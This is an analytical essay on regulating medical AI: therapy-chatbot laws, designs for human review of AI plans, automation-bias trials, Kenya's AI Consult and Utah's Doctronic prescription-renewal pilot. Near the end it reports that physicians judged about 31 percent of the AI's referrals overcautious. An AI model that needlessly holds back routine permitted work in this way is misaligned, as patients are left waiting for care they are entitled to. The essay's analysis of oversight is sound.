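The law can be both protective and paternalistic, since a safety rule protects buyers who don't know about a danger but is paternalistic toward the few who know about it and want the product anyway. If the ban rests on a lack of evidence about a chatbot's safety, even a soft paternalist could support it while researchers find out, because nobody can make a fully informed choice to be treated by a chatbot without knowing how safe it is. But if trials showed that the chatbot treated mild depression as safely and as well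 as therapists do, a soft paternalist would have to let an adult who had read the results and wanted to use it do so.

The Illinois Act doesn't allow any regulator to approve a chatbot that has done well in trials, so its developer would have to persuade the legislature to change the law. In March 2025, Michael Heinz, Nicholas Jacobson and co-authors reported a randomized trial of Therabot, a generative AI chatbot, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. People who used it improved more than people on a waiting list. The trial shows that researchers can test such systems. But it didn't compare Therabot with human therapists, and staff monitored the conversations for safety, so it doesn't show that the chatbot could safely work alone.

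Nevada forbids AI to provide mental health care, with fines of up to $15,000. Utah's House Bill 452 allows mental health chatbots, but they must disclose that they are AI before the first use, when a user returns after more than a week away, and whenever the user asks. The company may not sell users' health information or use what they type to target ads, except ads for the chatbot itself. Utah lets users decide whether to use a chatbot, and its rules address deception and exploitation but don't guarantee that the therapy is good.

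A ban does the most harm to people who can't get a therapist. If they turn instead to a general-purpose chatbot that doesn't claim to offer therapy, it may never have been tested for that use, and the ban could leave some of them less safe. Illinois could address this, and remove most of the paternalism, by exempting chatbots that pass trials run by someone other than their developers.

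## What makes review of an AI's plan independent and effective

In Illinois, a therapist may use an AI-generated treatment plan only after a licensed professional has reviewed and approved it. How much this protects the client depends on how thorough the review is. The client would see the same signature whether the therapist interviewed them again and rewrote half the plan or just clicked "approve" between appointments.

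Unlike disclosure, good review gives patients who can't judge a plan someone they can reasonably rely on to judge it. A named reviewer has also accepted responsibility for the plan. But the review must be independent, meaning that the reviewer did not produce the plan, does not make the same errors and has no stake in approving it. The reviewer must also be able to stop the plan.

### Four conditions

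A reviewer must know enough to detect errors in the plan. Suppose an AI planner recommends one of the newer anticoagulants for a patient with atrial fibrillation who also has a mechanical heart valve. Those drugs don't protect mechanical valves well enough, so the patient needs warfarin. A family doctor who doesn't know this could study the plan carefully and still approve it.

The reviewer also needs separate access to the evidence. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, describe a case in which an AI interviewed a patient, left pain in the upper right abdomen out of its notes, and therefore rated gallbladder inflammation as less likely. A doctor who read only the notes would have found the reasoning sound. To catch the mistake, she would have needed the interview transcript, which the doctors in the study did have.

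Even a reviewer with the skill and evidence to judge a plan may judge it badly if they gain from approving it. For example, an online clinic might pay its doctors $5 for each AI-written prescription they approve and nothing for those they refuse. But if a hospital blames doctors for approving bad plans and never for rejecting good ones, they will probably reject too many.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power and time to stop the plan. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, ran into this problem with AI Consult, a program that checks clinicians' decisions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) reports that Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. Testing showed that by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it uncomfortable to take it back, so Penda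 moved the check earlier. Similarly, a doctor who has to clear 120 plans an hour can reject any of them but has only 30 seconds to find a reason.

### Six ways to organize review

| Design | How it works | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off before treatment | The AI drafts a plan, and a doctor approves, edits or rejects it | A doctor's time on every plan, and a wait | Errors that a hurried or deferential doctor accepts |
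| Sampling afterwards | Treatment starts, and a doctor later checks some of the plans | A little of a doctor's time | Harm that happens before anyone looks; rare errors |
| Escalation | The AI sends uncertain cases to a doctor and proceeds with the rest | A doctor's time on the uncertain cases | Confident mistakes |
| Second opinion formed first | A doctor writes a plan before seeing the AI's, and someone resolves any difference | A full consultation for every patient | Mistakes that the doctor and the AI both make |
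| Second AI | Another AI system checks every plan and flags problems | Little money or time, apart from false alarms | Mistakes that both systems make |
| Approval of the system | A regulator or hospital tests the AI, then lets it act within limits | Large trials and continued monitoring | Errors peculiar to one patient; changes after the tests |

Doctors can sign off on an AI's replies during a conversation as well as after it. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chatbot from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes, and can edit them or take over the conversation. This limits how long a bad answer can go uncorrected, but the service can grow only as fast as it finds doctors.

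Checking a random sample of plans takes much less work than reviewing every plan, and it finds common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose a clinic issues 10,000 plans a month, checks 200 at random, and has a fault that affects 1 plan in 200. The chance that a month's sample contains no faulty plan is 0.995^200, or about 37 percent, and about 50 patients a month receive a faulty plan. Sampling therefore protects future patients more than current ones.

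Escalation directs doctors' time to the plans the AI is least certain about. *What Would It Take For AI To Prescribe Medications Without Human Supervision?* (Mesko, 2026) treats it as a requirement for autonomous prescribing and gives the example of a routine renewal for someone whose kidney function has recently worsened. A simple rule could catch that case, but errors in plans the AI is confident about are harder to catch. If an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 plans, and the 100 plans it flags contain 30 of them, the other 20 reach patients even if doctors catch every error in the flagged plans. A clinic could look for these errors by also checking a random sample of unflagged plans.

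A doctor who forms her own opinion before seeing the AI's plan can't anchor on it. A cardiologist who has already read "apixaban, 5 mg" will find it hard to approach the case as if she hadn't. But having doctors form an opinion first saves them no time, and saving time is often why the clinic bought the planner.

Using another AI as the reviewer costs little, but the two systems may make the same errors. If the planner makes 50 errors, a reviewing system that catches 80 percent of them leaves 10. One that runs on the same model as the planner might catch only 20 percent and leave 40, and the clinic may wrongly believe that it has checked everything.

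One option is to approve the system instead of each plan, as is done with insulin pumps, because nobody could review a dose every five minutes. This can be safest when the AI is very accurate and its task is narrow. But nobody reviews the individual patient's case, and the approval goes out of date when the software changes. Hospitals can combine these designs, as Utah's trials of AI prescribing do by reducing human review in phases.

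### Doctors reviewing AMIE

Google has used AMIE (the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), its experimental medical chatbot, to test sign-off before treatment. In a study by Vedadi and colleagues, AMIE interviewed patient actors by text without giving them a diagnosis or personal advice. It then wrote a clinical note and a draft message to the patient. Later, a primary care doctor read the note and transcript, made edits, and decided whether to send the message or arrange a follow-up.

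The study used 60 scenarios. For comparison, 20 early-career doctors and a group of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants did AMIE's job under the same rules. The 20 overseeing doctors didn't know whether a person or an AI had done each interview, and another 19 doctors rated the results.

AMIE with an overseer did better than either human group with an overseer. Raters judged the overall quality favorably in 68 percent of AMIE's cases, compared with 43 percent for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 35 percent for the early-career doctors. Overseeing AMIE also took a doctor about 40 percent less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

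The overseers' review was less impressive. They accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93 percent of scenarios, but raters approved of their decisions in only 50 percent. The overseers' edits made the diagnosis better in 4 of the 60 scenarios and worse in 13.

This may be unfair to the overseeing doctors. They were using unfamiliar software, couldn't ask the patient questions, and sometimes edited for purposes, such as billing, that the raters may not have considered. They also consistently corrected details that the AI had made up. They therefore seem to have been good at checking the note against the transcript but much worse at improving the AI's diagnosis.

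Google's next study, *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), used real patients and a much more labor-intensive form of review. AMIE interviewed 100 patients before urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic while a physician watched each chat live. The physician had to stop the chat if the patient was at risk of harming themselves or others, became very distressed because of the AI, might come to clinical harm, or asked to stop. No physician stopped a chat.

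None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03). The clinic also excluded emergencies, known pregnancies and mental health complaints. Some chats may have contained mistakes without being stopped, because the supervising physician was supposed to correct errors with the patient afterward.

The doctor who then saw the patient received the transcript and AMIE's possible diagnoses but not its treatment plan, so this study comes closer than the sign-off study to comparing two independent opinions. Evaluators who didn't know whether a plan came from AMIE or a doctor found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness, though they rated the doctors' plans as more practical and cost-effective. Google Research's *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* describes a larger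 trial with the American provider Included Health.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues tested for it in 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

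Doctors who got only sound advice scored 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got flawed advice on three of the six cases scored 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the average difference across all six cases was 14 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 8 to 20). If sound advice on the other three cases helped both groups equally, the difference on the three cases with flawed advice was about 28 points.

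The trial had no group without AI, so the gap could be because the flawed advice misled doctors, because those doctors lacked the help the others got, or both. In any case, training and the freedom to ignore the AI did not make them reliable reviewers of its advice.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a follow-up trial that tested a way to reduce this bias. The 72 doctors, all trained in AI, received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, colored according to the average rating of three language models from different families. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

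This is encouraging evidence for using other AI systems as reviewers, at least to direct a doctor's attention. The trial can't show how much of the benefit came from the traffic light and how much from the benchmark figure. Researchers had planted the errors, and three models might be worse at spotting the mistakes that language models make on their own.

### AI reviewing clinicians in Kenya

At Penda Health, clinicians make the decisions and an AI reviews them. The tool, AI Consult, runs as clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and see most primary care patients in Kenya, type their notes. A green light means no concerns, yellow is advisory, and red is a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

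Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, where some clinicians had AI Consult and others did not. Independent physicians rated 5,666 of the visits. Clinicians with AI Consult made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer treatment error for every 14 visits. Some of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose model AI Consult uses.

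The warnings worked only once clinicians acted on them. At first, 35 to 40 percent of visits ended with a red warning unresolved, about the same as among clinicians who couldn't see the warnings. The share fell to 20 percent after Penda made the program more reliable and encouraged staff to use it. Penda also had to make the program less strict about incomplete histories, because clinicians may start to ignore warnings that appear too often. A green light offered only modest reassurance, because physicians still found treatment errors in about a third of the visits that ended with one for treatment.

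A randomized trial then tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with AI, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45 percent reduction to an 8 percent increase.

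The trial did not show that AI review improved patients' health, though it did improve the clinicians' recorded diagnoses and treatment plans. Most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway, which makes a benefit hard to detect. A large benefit to one family also barely changes an average. For example, Michigan Public (2026) reports that one Nairobi clinician credits AI Consult with helping her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

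In the trial, an expert panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of AI advice that came with red warnings and rated 92 percent as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered their response unjustified in 72 percent of cases. These clinicians mostly gave good advice too little weight, whereas the doctors in Pakistan had trusted bad advice too much. Telling reviewers to be more skeptical would help them catch bad advice but also lead them to dismiss more good advice.

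### When the AI is more accurate than its reviewer

Independent and effective review is harder to achieve if the AI is usually right and the reviewer is right less often, which may already be true for some treatment decisions. *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* compared the AI system AMIE with 21 primary care doctors on 100 simulated cases that each covered several visits. Specialists judged AMIE's treatment reasoning to be no worse than the doctors'.

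Suppose a planner makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions about anticoagulants and gets 95 percent right. A reviewer working alone would get 80 percent right. If their errors are independent, the cases divide like this:

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Planner right** | 760 | 190 |
| **Planner wrong** | 40 | 10 |

The AI planner and the reviewer disagree in 230 cases. If the reviewer overrides the planner every time, she corrects 40 of its 50 errors but also replaces 190 right decisions with wrong ones. The clinic ends up with 200 wrong decisions instead of 50. That total doesn't depend on their errors being independent, because the process is exactly as accurate as the reviewer when her decision is always final.

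A hospital could easily fail to notice this. The 40 corrections are memorable, and each one seems to prove that human review is essential. The 190 harmful overrides look like ordinary clinical judgment, and most of those patients will never have a stroke or bleed that anyone traces to the override.

A weaker reviewer can still improve on the planner if she chooses her overrides well. Suppose she overrides only 40 decisions, each for a specific reason, and is right in 30 of those cases. The number of right decisions then rises from the planner's 950 to 950 + 30 − 10 = 970.

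A hospital can't tell from agreement rates which kind of reviewer it has. With a reviewer who approves everything, the agreement rate is 100 percent and 95 percent of final decisions are right. With the selective reviewer, the rate is 96 percent and 97 percent of decisions are right. With a reviewer who overrides the planner whenever they disagree, the rate is 77 percent and 80 percent of decisions are right. A high rate could mean that the planner is good, that the reviewer defers to it, or that both make the same mistakes.

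The cardiologist's best reasons for overriding the plan are therefore facts the planner lacked. She might learn that the patient had an unrecorded bleed while abroad, takes ibuprofen, or would rather risk a stroke than give up roofing. A feeling that she would have chosen differently is a much weaker reason. This fits the AMIE studies, in which doctors were good at removing invented details and wrote more practical plans but seldom improved the diagnosis.

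But this advice assumes the planner is 95 percent accurate for patients like the one in front of her. If it is less accurate than she is for people with severe kidney disease, she should trust her own judgment for those patients.

### Outcomes and panels

Following what happens to patients can help show whether the doctor or the AI was right. Brodeur and colleagues checked patients' charts eight weeks after their appointments and found that AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final one in 90 percent of cases. A hospital could record the planner's advice, the doctor's decision and the patient's outcome, and see which overrides turned out well.

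Checking plans against patient outcomes works better for diagnoses than for preventive drugs. Suppose 14 in 1,000 patients have a stroke each year under good plans, and 18 in 1,000 under slightly worse ones. By a standard approximation, a study would have to follow about 16,000 patients in each group for a year to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Simulations based on the Penda trial suggested that detecting modest differences in rare events such as deaths would take more than 100,000 patients.

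Outcomes also show only what happened under the plan the patient received. If the cardiologist overrides the planner and the patient bleeds, nobody knows whether the planner's choice would have been better. When both plans are reasonable, researchers could compare them fairly by randomly assigning patients to one or the other, but only patients who agree to this would be included.

Another way is to send disagreements to a panel of specialists, preferably without telling them which plan came from the AI. In India, a chatbot for community health workers similarly sends questions it can't answer to nurse-midwives, who vote on a reply.

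A panel has to be very accurate to be worth convening. In the anticoagulant example, the planner is right in 190 of the 230 disagreements, or 83 percent, so a panel that picks the right plan less often than that does worse than following the planner every time. A panel that is right 90 percent of the time raises the total to 760 + 207 = 967 right decisions, 17 more than the planner alone. To get this gain, the hospital has to convene a panel for almost a quarter of its patients, and the panel never sees the 10 cases in which the planner and reviewer made the same mistake.

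If three doctors were each 80 percent accurate and their errors were independent, their majority vote would be right about 90 percent of the time (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 ≈ 0.90). Their errors probably aren't independent, because one doctor has already got most of these cases wrong and others are likely to do the same. A panel makes more sense for the few disagreements in which a mistake would be serious and the reviewer can give a specific reason.

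### What professional bodies want

In a statement on AI adopted in October 2025, the World Medical Association (WMA) calls for a "physician-in-the-loop", meaning that a licensed physician must review all AI outputs, and have final authority over them, before they affect care. The WMA (2025) also wants hospitals to track how AI recommendations relate to doctors' final decisions, and patients to be able to request assessment by humans alone where feasible.

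Taken literally, the rule would forbid automated insulin pumps, since no physician reviews each dose. But the same statement allows AI to perform "specific, well-defined tasks" independently under human accountability. It also says that where patients can't realistically understand the technology, their consent may extend to "consent for governance", in which they place justified trust in doctors, institutions and regulators. Patients have good reason for this trust only if the oversight works.

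The American Medical Association (AMA) takes a similar position. At its 2026 annual meeting, it adopted policies that describe AI as an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. It opposes insurers' use of AI in place of physician review, and wants AI tools that review insurance claims to be audited every year and whenever the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines change significantly. In August it published a framework that keeps doctors central to patient care (Owens, 2026, *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*).

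In October the AMA published another framework, on AI agents. It holds that AI must earn clinical authority through evidence, according to Bruce (2026, *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*). This seems to leave more room for autonomy than a rule that AI may only assist, since the evidence might one day be good enough to justify it.

The World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI says humans should remain in control of health care systems and medical decisions. It also proposes a "human warranty", in which patients and clinicians help evaluate AI during its development and use, and humans supervise it at critical points. This is compatible with a doctor reviewing only some plans.

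The two medical associations represent doctors, whose work and income AI could affect, so they have a stake in requiring doctors' approval. They may still be right, but their confidence in physician review needs the same kind of evidence they ask of AI.

### Review in name only

Critics of mandatory sign-off argue that it can leave patients worse off than having no review:

1. Patients rely on a plan more heavily once they hear that a doctor has reviewed it.
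2. This extra reliance is reasonable only if the review would probably have caught a serious error.
3. Many reviews would not, because the doctor is rushed, sees only the AI's summary, or defers to the AI.
4. So telling patients about such reviews leads them to rely on plans more than they should.

The trials in Pakistan and the AMIE study make the third premise plausible, though neither measured review in ordinary practice. If the premise holds, nominal review damages consent in much the same way as not telling patients that a program chose their drug. Patients think a cardiologist has weighed the plan when she spent 20 seconds on it, so they may not ask questions they would have asked about an unreviewed plan. A legal right to human review has the same weakness if the human nearly always approves.

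A quick review may catch glaring errors, such as a dose ten times too high, but software can catch a wrong dose more reliably. It may also make somebody responsible, but it is unfair to hold a doctor responsible for an error she had no realistic chance of finding. Participants in the Houston focus groups run by Ulizio and colleagues disagreed about whether clinicians should take full responsibility for errors that result from AI. The WMA says that the physician must have final responsibility, but also that liability should be shared in proportion to each party's role.

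Hospitals can test whether their reviewers check plans carefully before signing them. They could plant errors in a few plans, as Qazi and colleagues did, and count how many the reviewers catch, with a safeguard to stop those plans from reaching patients. They should also include some unusual but correct plans, since otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything unusual would get a perfect score. If reviewers catch only 6 of 20 planted errors, the hospital shouldn't advertise that a doctor checks every plan. It could not have found this problem by measuring how often reviewers agree with the AI.

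The cardiologist can avoid false assurance by telling the patient what she checked. "I went through your medicines and kidney results, and the program had them right," she might say. "I didn't work out your stroke risk myself, because the program is usually better at that than I am."

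## Utah's trials of AI prescribing

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions, including those for anticoagulants. The plan is to reduce physicians' review of the system's decisions in stages. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called the program the first of its kind in the country. Doctronic also runs a free health chatbot.

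Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily set aside state rules for one company to learn whether the rules should change. The agency that enforces the rules has to agree, and in this case that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The parties signed a 12-month agreement in October 2025.

### How Doctronic renews a prescription

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (the signed version, despite its title) includes Doctronic's own description of the process:

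1. The patient opens a free account and proves their identity through an outside verification company.
2. They photograph the pill bottle or an old label. The AI matches the name to the patient and reads the drug and dose.
3. The AI checks Surescripts, a network that holds pharmacy records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, the case goes to a physician.
4. The AI takes a history in eight parts. It confirms the drug and dose, the condition being treated, whether the drug is working, any side effects, other medicines and supplements, recent illnesses and blood tests, allergies, and current symptoms.
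5. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a 30-, 60- or 90-day supply or refers the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacist sees that an AI generated the renewal and can send it to a Doctronic physician.

The AI can't start a new drug or change a dose. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician.

The original formulary, the list of drugs the AI may renew, had 192 entries, from blood pressure drugs, antidepressants and contraceptives to vitamin C and melatonin. It excluded controlled substances. A patient with atrial fibrillation could renew apixaban or rivaroxaban but not warfarin. The list also included ibuprofen, which doesn't appear in the pharmacy record if the patient buys it without a prescription.

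### Three phases of review

Under the original agreement, a Utah-licensed physician would review the renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy received them. Physicians would review the next 1,000 patients' renewals after the pharmacy received them. From then on, they would check 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

The state has since changed the first phase so that each group of medications must reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and the office must approve the move to the second phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. This is a big improvement because only five of the 192 entries are anticoagulants or other drugs that prevent clots. Under the earlier rule, if renewals had been spread evenly over the list, physicians would have checked six or seven for those drugs (250 × 5 ÷ 192) before the AI started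 sending them to pharmacies by itself. The FAQ doesn't define the groups, but if they match the nine classes in the formulary, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 renewals before every group can advance.

Oversight in the second phase is less clear. The agreement calls for review of all 1,000 cases, but Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check a 10 percent sample.

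### What patients learn before they agree

Before the AI discusses a renewal, Doctronic must give the patient its name and contact details, say that they are interacting with generative AI (as Utah's general disclosure law also requires in some cases), explain how it will use and share their data, and tell them how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge receiving this information. In its proposal, which is part of the agreement, Doctronic also says it will notify patients of the program, get their consent to take part, and let them request a physician's review at any point.

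The table compares these terms with Beauchamp and Faden's seven elements of consent.

| Element | What the agreement provides | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | An identity check | Any check that the patient can make the decision |
| Voluntariness | A physician's review on request | Little, if the physician is easy to reach |
| Disclosure | Company, use of AI, data use, complaints | Drug risks, alternatives, the AI's error rate |
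| Recommendation | The AI's decision that renewal is appropriate | Any duty to give the patient its reasons |
| Understanding | Acknowledgment of the notice | Any check that the patient understood it |
| Decision | The patient asks for the renewal | Nothing |
| Authorization | Consent to take part | A clear statement of who decides in each phase |

A photograph of a pill bottle doesn't show that the patient is competent to consent. The formulary includes donepezil and memantine, which treat dementia, and a relative could be typing for the patient.

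Doctronic could fairly answer that its patients already take the drug, so a doctor should have explained the risks and alternatives when they started. The agreement does not waive any disclosure law, so any duty that courts would impose still applies. Ordinary clinics also renew many prescriptions without discussing the risks again. But patients forget what doctors tell them, and someone who started apixaban at 70 may have weaker kidneys at 78. The AI already asks about side effects, and it could also remind patients in the same conversation which kinds of bleeding are dangerous.

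Leaving out the error rate is harder to excuse, because no earlier doctor could have told the patient about it. Nobody knew the rate when the program started, but the company could have told patients that it was unknown and that a physician was checking every renewal.

Patients also need to know when that stops, but nothing in the agreement requires Doctronic to tell them which phase they are in. According to the FAQ, every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician, who approves it "either directly or through the protocol" set for the AI. In the later phases, a patient could see a doctor's name on the prescription and reasonably assume that the doctor had read their answers. The agreement also exempts the AI from the state's rule that telehealth services must keep medical records and make them available to patients, which could make it harder for a patient to discover that the AI had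 recorded an answer wrongly.

### The Medical Licensing Board's letter

In a letter dated April 20, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the program immediately. The board had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its main medical argument was that a renewal is a clinical decision:

1. Each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and new interactions, and check that the drug still works.
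2. Doing this safely takes a licensed practitioner's judgment.
3. Patients who keep renewing without it may stay on outdated or poor treatment for months or years.
4. So the AI should not authorize renewals until the state and the board have discussed how to do it safely.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had vetted the plan, and that the AI's questions covered the same topics as a doctor's. It also noted that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter and suggested they should have acted in a public meeting.

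The reply answers the demand for immediate suspension well, since patients in the first phase had a doctor's review. It is a much weaker answer to the board's second premise, which matters most once physicians stop reviewing renewals beforehand. But the board probably overstates how carefully clinicians review ordinary renewals. The state later observed that covering clinicians often approve them from a queue with little individual review.

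Outside critics focused on the later phases. The consumer group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". It cited two journal articles, one by the law professor Michelle Mello in *JAMA Health Forum* and one by Sara Gerke and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. According to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*, Mello found that Utah had set up meaningful guardrails, but that there was little evidence from before the launch and that independent evaluation was needed.

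Doctronic's proposal cites a study of its AI, but the study tested diagnosis and treatment planning in urgent care, not prescription renewal. In 500 appointments held by video or phone, the AI's first diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. A patient with a sore throat needs a diagnosis and perhaps a short course of treatment, but to renew a prescription for apixaban, the program has to detect what has changed since the last one.

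The state and the board have since set up a joint working group, and board members now give feedback on proposals before the office approves them.

### Missing health records

The AI has the patient's answers and pharmacy dispensing records. It doesn't normally have access to the patient's medical record, which might show declining kidney function or a hospital's note to stop the drug. In its *Policy Memorandum* of May 6, 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy considered whether to make access to the record a condition of renewal. The options were to require either the record or a free telehealth appointment, to recommend these and document why patients declined, or to change nothing.

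The office chose to recommend them, and its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Other services already renew prescriptions without a full record. Utah pharmacists, for example, can give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file.
2. The formulary already leaves out the drugs for which the record would matter most.
3. Requiring the record would keep out people who have no regular doctor, by one estimate about 22 percent of Utah adults.
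4. So the extra safety isn't worth the lost access.

The office itself qualifies the first premise by noting that a local pharmacist may know the patient and an emergency doctor can examine them. It also says that past records are most useful in managing chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need. The second premise fits badly with the rest of the memorandum, where the office asks for current laboratory results before the program renews anticoagulants. The third premise does not account for the free appointment, which would be open to a patient without a regular doctor. The requirement would exclude only patients who had no accessible record and also declined to talk to a clinician, though even a video call is an obstacle for some people.

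A patient may reasonably decline to share their medical record. To make an informed choice, they should first be told what information the program will lack, such as their kidney test results. Asking for their reason after they decline doesn't give them that information.

The memorandum proposed stricter rules for particular drugs. Before every renewal of apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel (another drug that prevents clots), the AI would ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine or stool, symptoms of bleeding in the brain, new use of aspirin or drugs like ibuprofen, and recent or planned procedures. Any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first supply would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about day 90, with physician review twice a year after that. The memorandum also proposed limiting steroids and one diuretic, and removing flecainide, a drug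 for irregular heartbeats.

These are good rules for anticoagulants because they don't rely on the patient to know what matters. The FAQ confirms that the state removed flecainide, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the Medical Board, lists better access to records and clearer procedures for certain drugs among the program's improvements, but doesn't give their exact terms.

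### Consent and the right to sue

The office also read Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor-patient relationship. The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The agreement with the state had already preserved patients' legal remedies. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the other two.

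Consenting to treatment doesn't waive a claim for negligence. A patient who agrees to take apixaban accepts that the drug may cause bleeding even if everyone does their job properly, but doesn't agree to careless prescribing. Suppose the patient tells the program that their stools have turned black, a sign of bleeding in the gut, and it renews the drug anyway. The patient agreed to treatment based on their answers, and the program renewed the drug despite what they reported.

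A promise not to sue is a separate agreement, and American courts have often refused to enforce such promises in medicine. In *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963), California's highest court invalidated one that a hospital had made a patient sign on admission, partly because people who need care are in no position to bargain. This weakens the argument a company could make that adults should be free to sign such a promise in exchange for cheap or free care. The argument is weaker still if patients don't know the AI's error rate, since they can't judge what they are giving up. The promise would also give the company less reason to reduce errors that only it can fix.

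Patients who keep the right to sue may still not know whom to sue. Under the Doctronic agreement, the Division of Professional Licensing won't enforce certain rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a physician who is only the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the FAQ's statement that licensing standards for the responsible professionals "are untouched". The physician can still be sued, and companies in the program must carry malpractice insurance or insure themselves. But Mello told the radio program Marketplace that courts have not yet settled whether the company behind the AI bears the responsibility a signing doctor would (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026). Until they do, a patient who authorizes a renewal can't be sure who has accepted responsibility for it.

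### The first results

After about three months, the state reported that it knew of no serious safety incidents. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* adds that disagreements between the AI and physicians carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system found possible weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have strong evidence that patients benefited.

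Results for the first five months came out in May and are scaled here to 1,000 renewal requests. The AI recommended renewal for 720 and sent the other 280 to a physician. Physicians agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations (91 percent) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 65. A second physician reviewed those 65 and would have renewed about 43. Neither physician was ready to approve the remaining 22 or so, about 3 percent of the AI's recommendations. Physicians considered about 87 of the 280 referrals (31 percent) overcautious.

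The state reported that at least one physician approved 97 percent of the AI's recommendations. The review method favored a high figure, because a second physician checked only the cases the first had questioned and might have questioned some of the 655 that the first approved. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, so they may have had a stake in approval, and they judged only from the information its AI had gathered. The state has started an independent evaluation.

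According to slides for the Medical Board, physicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The American College of Physicians warned in June 2026 that agreement rates alone don't establish that the tool is safe to use independently. For example, two doctors and an AI working from the same old test results can all approve apixaban for a patient whose kidneys have since failed.

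The agreement also sets no passing score for the rates it lists for Doctronic to measure. Legion Health, which has a similar agreement for psychiatric drugs, must reach more than 98 percent agreement over its first 250 cases and 99 percent over the next 1,000. Doctronic's rates of 91 and 97 percent would both fall short of that standard, though the two companies may not count agreement in the same way.

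### How much a clean record proves

Suppose physicians review a number of renewals, n, and find no serious errors. The true error rate, p, could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate at which a record this clean would occur only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which means p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 250 renewals, this gives about 1.2 percent. The table shows what other numbers of clean reviews would establish.

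| Renewals reviewed without a serious error | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors that rate would cause in 10,000 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 295 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 119 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 10 |

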